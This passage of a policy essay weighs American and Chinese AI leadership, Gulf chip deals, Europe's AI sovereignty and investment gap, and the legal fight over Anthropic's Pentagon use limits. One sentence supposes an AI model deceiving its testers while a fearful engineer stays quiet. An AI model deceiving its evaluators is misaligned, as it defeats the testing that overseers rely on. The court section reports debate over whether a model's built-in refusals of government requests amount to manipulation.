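The argument barely applies to the Chinese engineer. The Party abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and its own rule has no scheduled end. A leader's death might bring a gentler successor. But AI that watched officials as closely as it watches dissidents would also make it easier for one leader to control the Party, and rivals within the Party are among the few people who have ever been able to restrain its leader.

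The argument from time is strongest for work, such as securing power grids, whose benefits come late and whose dangers depend on abilities the present government doesn't have yet.

### Whether a democratic lead keeps AI from autocrats

If the point of an American lead is to keep powerful AI from autocrats, the American government should be doing that, but its record is mixed.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. The H200 was a generation older, but far better than anything the US had allowed Nvidia to sell there in the previous two years. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying H200s because it wanted them to use Chinese chips, and for a while this did more than US policy to keep H200s out of China.

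The Gulf states have had better access to American AI technology. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's chairman is also the Emirates' national security adviser, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. V-Dem's democracy scores are 0.08 for the Emirates, 0.05 for Saudi Arabia and 0.04 for China.

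This danger has a precedent. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the United Arab Emirates hack the phones of activists and journalists. One of the targets, Ahmed Mansoor, has been in prison since 2017.

Officials defend the Gulf sales by saying that American companies will run much of the equipment, that Washington can attach security conditions, and that the Gulf would otherwise buy from Huawei. The conditions may well keep chips from reaching China, but they do much less to stop a Gulf government from using AI on its own people. The Huawei argument is weak because, by Anthropic's figures, Huawei makes only a few percent as much processing power as Nvidia and has plenty of customers at home.

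Gulf funds also invest in American AI companies. The Emirati fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and in Anthropic in 2026, and Qatar's sovereign fund has backed both Anthropic and xAI. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He distinguished taking investment from building data centres in the Gulf, which he thought would give autocrats real power over the technology.

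The distinction is sensible, because a shareholder without a vote gets profits and not model weights. But investors who have supplied billions of dollars can refuse to invest again, so a company that expects to need more of their money has a reason not to offend them. Amodei's reasoning is also the competition argument applied to companies, since he feared that Anthropic would fall behind rivals who took the money.

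Export controls still serve a purpose, because they leave China's AI companies with much less compute than America's. But the record undermines the idea that a democracy's lead in AI advances democracy in general. The lead lets an elected government choose which autocrats get AI, and so far it has chosen the ones it does business with.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Some people think Americans exaggerate how bad a Chinese lead would be. The Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with control, so it has a strong motive to stop an AI that nobody can control. It already supervises its technology companies closely and has put other aims ahead of speed, as when it turned away American chips. Chinese courts have ruled against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its companies also publish the weights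 of many of their models, which would spread the benefits of a lead more widely than closed American models do.

The last point is the weakest, because the Party might forbid companies to publish weights once Chinese models were the best and most dangerous in the world. The Party's fear of losing control is more convincing, but it protects outsiders only from an AI that also threatens the Party. The Party's habit of punishing people who raise alarms could weaken even that protection. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who noticed that a model was deceiving its testers might keep quiet for fear of similar treatment.

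The case that a Chinese lead would be worse starts with how the Party treats people under its control. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) says that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned and that no one has been held accountable for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. It also describes forced assimilation in Tibet and a repressive security regime in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is the most telling example for foreigners because it had a free press and independent courts before the Party tightened its control. V-Dem now gives it a score of 0.14, compared with 0.70 for Taiwan, which Beijing claims.

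China's government currently treats its own people clearly worse than the American government does. No Chinese court or voter can make it stop mistreating them, and no date is set for replacing it. The American government has done serious harm, but judges have reversed some of it and voters have just taken Congress away from the president's party.

How much it matters which country leads depends on what the lead allows. If it means a few months of better software, neither country can impose its system on the other, and most people's lives would be similar whichever was ahead. If it lets one country dominate the world, a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, provided that Americans could still vote their government out. But AI that powerful might also let a president ignore Congress, the courts and the voters, so the best reason to prefer an American lead is least reliable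 in this case.

The two countries are still not equal, because a free press and lawyers who can oppose the government are worth having when such AI arrives. But a builder who relies on that difference has to help preserve it. Marginal Revolution suggests that a good outcome needs enthusiasm for technology and a little of the anti-war ideologies of the 1960s and '70s, "skeptical of Uncle Sam himself".

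### People who vote in neither country

A Kenyan or a Brazilian has less reason to care about the scores, because they measure how a government treats the people it rules, not how it treats foreigners. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas. That month Denmark, which ranks first in the world on V-Dem's index, was resisting American pressure to give up Greenland. The United States has also imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. AI could make it easy to extend such penalties to thousands of people whose opinions or activism displeased the American government.

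China also uses coercion abroad. Its coast guard fires water cannon at Philippine boats, and its agents pursue critics who have fled overseas. Which government a person has more reason to fear therefore depends on where they live. Someone in Taipei has good reason to want China behind in AI, while someone in Caracas or Nuuk may be more worried about the United States. People disagree even there, since many Venezuelans were glad to see their president go.

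For most of the world, the best outcome may be that neither country gets far ahead. A government that can buy from two competing suppliers can bargain over price, privacy and conditions, and can turn to the other if one becomes hostile. But a close race also encourages haste, and the dangers would extend to third countries, so they have an interest in both suppliers being careful. Neither the American researcher nor the Chinese engineer can claim to be building for the sake of people in those countries without asking what they want. In Gallup's worldwide polling, more people disapprove than approve of the leadership of both the United States and China.

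## Sovereignty and Europe's investment gap

Europe is a good place to test whether a state has to lead in AI. It is rich and mostly democratic, with strong universities and more than 500 million people, but none of its companies is at the frontier. If falling behind leaves a country at another's mercy, some of the harm should already be visible there.

Europeans mostly discuss the problem as one of technological sovereignty, a state's ability to obtain and run key technology without another state's permission. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), distinguishes sovereignty over infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country can have some of these and lack others. For example, a German hospital could keep its records in Frankfurt but analyse them with an American model running on Taiwanese chips.

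### A reason to build and a reason against dominance

People who want Europe to build its own AI argue that whoever supplies a technology can withdraw it or dictate terms. Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade, warns against letting Europe become "a playground for foreign powers", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that favours a huge European build-up, also argues that holding half of the world's compute would deter other countries from cutting Europe off.

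The sovereignty argument, unlike the competition argument, applies even if the supplier isn't a tyranny. Even a decent American president answers to American voters and might cut Europeans off from AI to please them. Sovereignty also sets a lower target than leading in AI, which only one state can do. A state needs just enough AI to keep its hospitals and power grids running, and any number of states can have that at once.

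For the same reason, sovereignty counts against any one state's dominance. If Europeans shouldn't need Washington's permission to run their hospitals, Kenyans shouldn't need it either. The Chinese engineer can make the same argument against American export controls. A European who builds for sovereignty is resisting part of Anthropic's plan for an American lead, even if she shares the company's fear of the Chinese Communist Party.

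But while sovereignty protects states from one another, it doesn't protect people from their own state. A police surveillance system and a hospital's records system are equally sovereign if both run on domestic models.

### How large the gap is

The AI Index reports investment in private AI companies and the number of models that Epoch AI considers notable, for instance because they advanced the state of the art. To compare economies of different sizes, the table also shows investment as a share of GDP, using the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 of roughly $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China, $21 trillion for the EU and $4 trillion for the UK.

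| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Investment per $1,000 of GDP | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $9.30 | 50 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $0.60 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $1.50 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | $15.0 billion | $0.70 | 1 |

The last row is the Index's European total of $20.9 billion minus Britain's share, so it includes a few countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland. The one notable model in that row was French.

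Adjusting for GDP reduces the American investment lead over continental Europe from 19 times to about 13 times, so the size of the American economy explains little of it. A few very large deals explain some of the rest. In 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $13 billion in another. Excluding those two rounds, the United States still attracted 11 times as much as Europe including Britain, compared with almost 14 times when they are included. The Next Web (2026) reports that California attracted $218 billion. The other 49 states, whose combined economy is about as large as that of the EU and Britain together, attracted about $68 billion, more than three times as much as Europe.

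The gap in the number of companies is smaller than the gap in investment. Stanford HAI counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 348 in Britain, Germany and France. Europeans start AI companies but rarely raise billions for them. The investment gap is also growing fast, since private AI investment rose by 160 percent in the United States in 2025 and by 7 percent in Europe.

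Europe is far behind in both the OECD's and Stanford's figures, but the two differ on how Britain compares with the rest of Europe. *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports OECD figures for venture capital only, in which the whole EU gets barely as much as Britain. Stanford's figures imply that the continent gets about two and a half times as much as Britain.

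Relative to GDP, China's companies attracted slightly less private investment than Europe's, yet they produced 30 notable models. Government money made up some of the difference. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Large companies also pay for research out of their own revenue, which these investment figures leave out. Alibaba alone released 11 notable models in 2025. Europe has no internet company of that size, and an investment fund can't create one in a few years.

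The United States is also far ahead in compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate by country, which put the United States at about 75 percent, China at about 10 percent and the EU third. Stanciuc puts Europe's share of AI data centre capacity at about 5 percent.

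These figures measure different things because, as Epoch AI points out, a company may build its data centres abroad. An American-owned data centre in Ireland counts towards Europe's capacity by location and America's by ownership. Location and ownership both matter for sovereignty, since the Irish police can enter the building but the American owner can cut off everyone's access to the computers.

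### What Europe plans to spend

The best-known figure for Europe's investment gap comes from Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who estimated in September 2024 that the EU needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment every year. Only about €150 billion of that was for digital technology of all kinds, and the rest was for energy, defence and other purposes. Quoting the full sum as the cost of catching up in AI therefore exaggerates that cost several times over.

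The same caution applies to a forecast from the consultancy Oxford Economics. *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the firm expects private investment of every kind to grow by 40 percent in the United States between 2021 and the end of 2027, after inflation. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Britain is just under 12 percent. Oxford Economics names AI as the main cause of the gap, but the percentages also include investment in ordinary factories and offices.

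The EU's most concrete plan for AI is to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the European Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing 19 AI data centres. Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, gives mid-2028 as the target opening date and warns of a financing problem.

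The whole €30 billion, about $34 billion, is less than half of Google's capital spending in 2025. The sites would also add little to Europe's share of the world's compute. According to Stanford HAI, the world has AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and the total has more than tripled every year since 2022. If the total only doubles each year until mid-2028, and each gigafactory chip is equivalent to five H100s, the seven sites would then hold under 4 percent of the world's compute. If the total keeps growing as fast as it has, they would hold about 1 percent.

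In November 2026, after a summit in Dublin, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen named a far larger sum, saying that Europe needed €500 billion for more compute, its own frontier models and other AI investment, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The money would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. At the exchange rate McNeil uses, it equals about two years of American private AI investment at the 2025 level, but it is an estimate of need rather than a budget. Von der Leyen also promised a proposal on financing technological sovereignty. Later that month, the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to address the investment gap in critical technology, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

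At the end of the month, her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, recommended raising Europe's share of world compute to 15 percent by 2030. EUbusiness lists this among ten proposed initiatives, which the Commission will review. The economists and former officials in Stanciuc's article had proposed the same target in September.

Raising Europe's share of the world's capacity from 5 to 15 percent would require more than tripling its own, because the world's total will keep growing. If that total doubles every year for four years, Europe will need 48 times its present capacity. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it costs in the United States and China, and the chips would still be mostly American. Someone could support the target as a direction, but it would be unwise to plan a company around Europe reaching it.

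Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, is Europe's closest equivalent to a frontier developer. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round by a European technology company. OpenAI's round the year before was almost 12 times as large. McNeil writes that Mistral hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

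Mistral's investors make it look less independent than its slogan suggests. South Korea's Samsung led the round, and Nvidia, BlackRock and the American venture firm a16z took part. The co-leaders included the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. A minority shareholder usually can't shut a company down, so the foreign investors matter less than who makes the chips. Mistral has also announced on its site a collaboration with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. A European who wants to avoid doing business with autocrats therefore can't assume that a European employer will avoid it too.

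### What dependence has cost so far

In the most famous case, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. President Trump had imposed sanctions on Khan in February, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

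Both sides therefore accept that Khan lost access, but they disagree about whether Microsoft cut him off or the court did so to protect its own service. The difference hardly matters to someone choosing a supplier, because either way an order from Washington led to an official in the Netherlands losing his email. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

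Sanctions have also affected private life. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

A supplier's government can also demand data. That June, a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He added that it hadn't happened. The Commission report that McNeil quotes warns of the same danger and notes that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American. (The Commission wants money for sovereignty, so it has a reason to stress such dangers.)

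Depending on another country can do far more harm in a war. In March 2025 the US government stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images that the US had paid for. The suspension lasted only about a week, but Ukrainian soldiers were fighting the whole time.

None of these cases involves frontier AI, but several others do:

- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including 17 EU members such as Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.
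- In 2024 Meta refused to release its Llama models that handle images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.
- In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The launch partners it named were American.
- Two months later, people from American industry and universities were asking their own government to free another of Anthropic's models.

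Anthropic's restriction was sensible, because attackers would have wanted Mythos Preview as much as defenders did. But a European bank without access had to wait while American banks could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. This is the clearest case where having a leading company at home would have helped. Britain had no such company either, but its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview early, probably because it had spent years becoming good at such tests.

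Meta's decision is weaker evidence of dependence. Europe had chosen to regulate, Meta had chosen not to comply, and Europeans could use other models.

China has leverage as well. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The chips were simple and cheap, and leading the world in AI would not have given Europe any more of them.

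A European frontier model would have prevented very little of this. Khan needed an email provider outside American control, the carmakers needed a second source of basic chips, and Ukraine needed satellites. These cases are good reasons to pay for alternatives to foreign suppliers, but much weaker reasons to spend hundreds of billions of euros on overtaking OpenAI.

The economic cost is harder to see. Draghi found that Europe had largely missed the profits of the internet, and that technology companies explained most of the difference between European and American productivity growth over the previous twenty years. The same could happen with AI, with the owners and employees of the leading companies living and paying taxes outside Europe.

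Users, however, get many of the benefits wherever they live. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, and most of the tools are free or nearly free. Europeans can use most of the same tools. Despite its lead, the United States ranks 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28 percent, behind countries including France and Spain.

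### Managing without the lead

The leaders also depend on Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, relies on those machines. Stanciuc describes a proposal for a group of willing European countries to use such chokepoints as leverage.

The threat would be awkward to carry out. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Factories could keep using the machines they already have, at least until those machines needed service. Europe would also be among the first to run short of chips. The Dutch government has used ASML as leverage, but mostly at America's request, by refusing to let it sell its best machines to China. Still, the threat can be useful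 even if no one carries it out, because an American official who wants to cut off Europe's AI has to consider how Europe might use ASML in response.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), the document behind that proposal, covers both building frontier AI at home and securing access to foreign systems. It concentrates on access, which it favours because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. But a guarantee of access depends on the government that gives it, and a new American president could cancel it.

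A guarantee is therefore worth more if Europe could keep working for a while without it. An AI service that runs in Virginia can stop within the hour, but chips in a European data centre keep running, and a company can keep using published weights it has already downloaded. Nobody can recall Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so a French ministry could fall back on that or on a Mistral model. The ministry would lose some quality, would eventually need new chips, and would have to check Kimi K3 carefully for hidden flaws and political bias. But a fallback some months out of date is far better than none, and it would make threats to cut Europe off less frightening.

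More compute in Europe would not necessarily speed up the global AI race. Europe 2031 argues that factories are already making AI chips at close to full capacity, so the chips Europe bought would mostly be ones that other buyers would otherwise have received. Europe would gain some independence, and American companies would have slightly fewer chips. But Europe would speed up the race if it used the compute to try to build AGI itself, because a third competitor would give the existing two another reason to hurry.

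Some Europeans would rather compete in robots and factory machinery. Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* that officials consider the EU uniquely placed to lead in such "physical AI". Snabe's blueprint makes a similar case, though he chairs Siemens, which sells industrial equipment. Europe does have skilled manufacturers and valuable industrial data, but the claim that it is uniquely placed is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2024, when China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and installations fell in Germany and Italy.

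Finally, the EU can regulate what companies sell to its 450 million people. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there, so Europe can demand safety tests of models it could not build itself. Regulators can't force a company to sell, as Meta showed, and the Trump administration has attacked European technology rules. But few companies want to give up so many customers for long. This market gives Europe at least as much influence over American AI as gigafactories are likely to.

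### Whether weakness means a state must lead

Europe's experience supports the claim that weakness is harmful. The harms so far include a prosecutor's loss of email, delayed access to a model that could find security flaws, and a smaller share of the industry's profits. Some were serious for the people involved, but they fall far short of foreign domination.

The evidence doesn't support the further claim that a state must lead in AI regardless of its policies. If every state that fell behind lost its independence, almost every country would already have lost it. Denmark and Norway have no frontier AI company and govern themselves better than the leading countries do. In most of these cases, Europeans were vulnerable because they had only one supplier, and they could fix that without overtaking anyone.

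Advocates of leading in AI can reply that all this evidence comes from a time when AI did little of Europe's work. If AI comes to run most offices, losing access could be like losing electricity. That risk is a good reason to invest in more independence now, because data centres take years to build. But it raises the value of reliable access and a working fallback much more than the value of being first.

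The reply becomes more serious if one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Europe would then get very little protection from its contracts, its email servers, or seven gigafactories with a few percent of the world's compute. Its best hope would be to help stop anyone from getting that far ahead, and it has some influence over that through ASML and its own market.

Europe's example gives the American researcher less reason to fear that losing the lead in AI would leave her country helpless, which is the fear behind the competition argument. Even in second place, the United States would have its own chips, companies and army, and would be much stronger than Europe is today. Losing the lead to China might still be bad.

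### What the founder should ask

Sovereignty gives the European founder a reason to choose the local firm only if its customers could keep working after American suppliers cut it off. She should ask its managers which suppliers could stop the product tomorrow. If the firm sells a rented American model under a European brand, joining it would do almost nothing for Europe's independence. If it runs open weights on chips it owns, her twenty engineers could make a real difference, especially since the firm would struggle to replace them.

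At the American firm, she would have better models to work with and probably more money. She would also have to follow American sanctions, so she might have to close the account of a judge like Guillou. If she mainly objects to the American government, following its sanctions would conflict with her views much more directly than the nationality of her employer's shareholders would.

The case for sovereignty is weaker if her most serious objection is to her own government. If its police were using AI against journalists, a foreign supplier might refuse to help them, but a local firm that depends on the government for contracts and electricity would find it harder to refuse. By making the government independent of foreign suppliers, she could remove one of the few outside checks on it. EU membership doesn't rule out such a government, as Hungary's low democracy score shows.

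She could still work on hospital software and refuse police contracts, or choose a firm that sells in so many countries that no single ministry can threaten it. If she thinks the government has no right to rule, she can move the company to another EU country and keep its access to the whole European market. The American researcher and the Chinese engineer can't escape their governments as easily. But the government she left could still buy her product, or download the model if the firm publishes the weights.

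## Setting limits on how the state may use the technology

The founder could sell her software to hospitals and turn the police away. Frontier companies can't separate the uses of their models as easily, so some sell to the state but set use limits, which are conditions on what the customer may do with the AI. This may sound ideal to the American researcher, because her work could help defend the country and a contract would rule out the uses she objects to.

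Anthropic set such limits for the Pentagon, and by March 2026 it was suing the US government in two courts over the consequences.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed, based partly on the two sides' emails.

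Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time.

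In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. The clause lets the government use a system for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

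Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president that month. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, took this as a sign that the company might switch off its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

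Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

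Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, but he did not reject military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and said Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

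The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It was much narrower than his announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

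### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March: suspended the designation | April: left the designation in force |
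| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that the Pentagon had broken section 3252 and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

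The government's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. But in April it had been discussing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos.

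A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist. But Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, found that the administration was not entirely united about the company.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw the risk differently. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even with noble intentions, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change a model once it is installed, but the majority thought this didn't matter because the Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk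 label on Anthropic* that the judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

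Henderson's reading seems more convincing. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any developer as a supply-chain risk. The majority's best answer is that the law is about danger to the military, and a model that refuses an order in combat is dangerous whatever its maker intended. But the Pentagon could avoid that danger by testing each new version before using it, which it already does, or by buying another model.

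The two courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth acted only when it refused a contract term. Lin points out that Anthropic's limits had also existed for years, and that Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both motives probably played a part. A supplier that refuses quietly may escape punishment if Lin is right about the main motive, but not if the majority is right.

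On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the Pentagon has already stopped using Anthropic's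 products, and it would not have to start again if Anthropic won.

### Whether a supplier may refuse an elected government

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president, not Amodei. The majority held that the president and the Secretary of War have to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something critical while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

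This argument also applies to companies that Anthropic's admirers dislike. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. One businessman's opinion about the risk of escalation limited what an elected government could do in a war of self-defence. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders proposed something similar in December 2025, when they told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the government's position, because no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack.

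Anthropic argues that it never tried to run military operations. It declined two uses and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It refused to let Claude kill people without supervision because its engineers, who know how Claude fails, didn't think it was reliable enough. It refused the surveillance use because it thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen, so existing law was a poor guide to what Americans had agreed to.

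An elected government's authority over the army does not give it a claim on every engineer's work. Congress can create such a claim, as it did with the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth chose not to use that act. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers freely. The Pentagon's ability to buy elsewhere satisfies much of the democratic argument, which doesn't justify also forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

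The argument is stronger when the government has no other supplier, because a company's refusal to provide a critical system would then amount to a veto over policy. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors, which undercuts his complaint that Anthropic was seizing a veto. The availability of other vendors also means that Anthropic's refusal could do little by itself to prevent the uses it objected to.

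"Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. At first the government's own lawyers usually decide, often in secret. They approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which ran for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise it. A supplier that had agreed to any lawful use in 2010 would have had no contractual reason to object.

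### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But the excerpts it published first let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow depend heavily on existing law.

The weapons clause bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Critics objected that this permits autonomous weapons wherever the rules don't require human control. The main rule is a 2023 Pentagon directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI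 answered that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. That would prevent a future Secretary from loosening the limit by changing the rules, but the clause would still permit autonomous weapons wherever the rules at signing didn't require human control.

The first version of the surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After several days of criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company announced stronger wording. The new clause bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

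The new wording deals with purchased data, which was one of Anthropic's main worries, and is much better than the first version. Its weakness is the word "intentionally". American agencies that spy on foreigners also pick up many Americans' messages, which they call incidental collection, and an agency could argue that searching those messages is not intentional domestic surveillance. The clause also does not protect foreigners such as the European founder.

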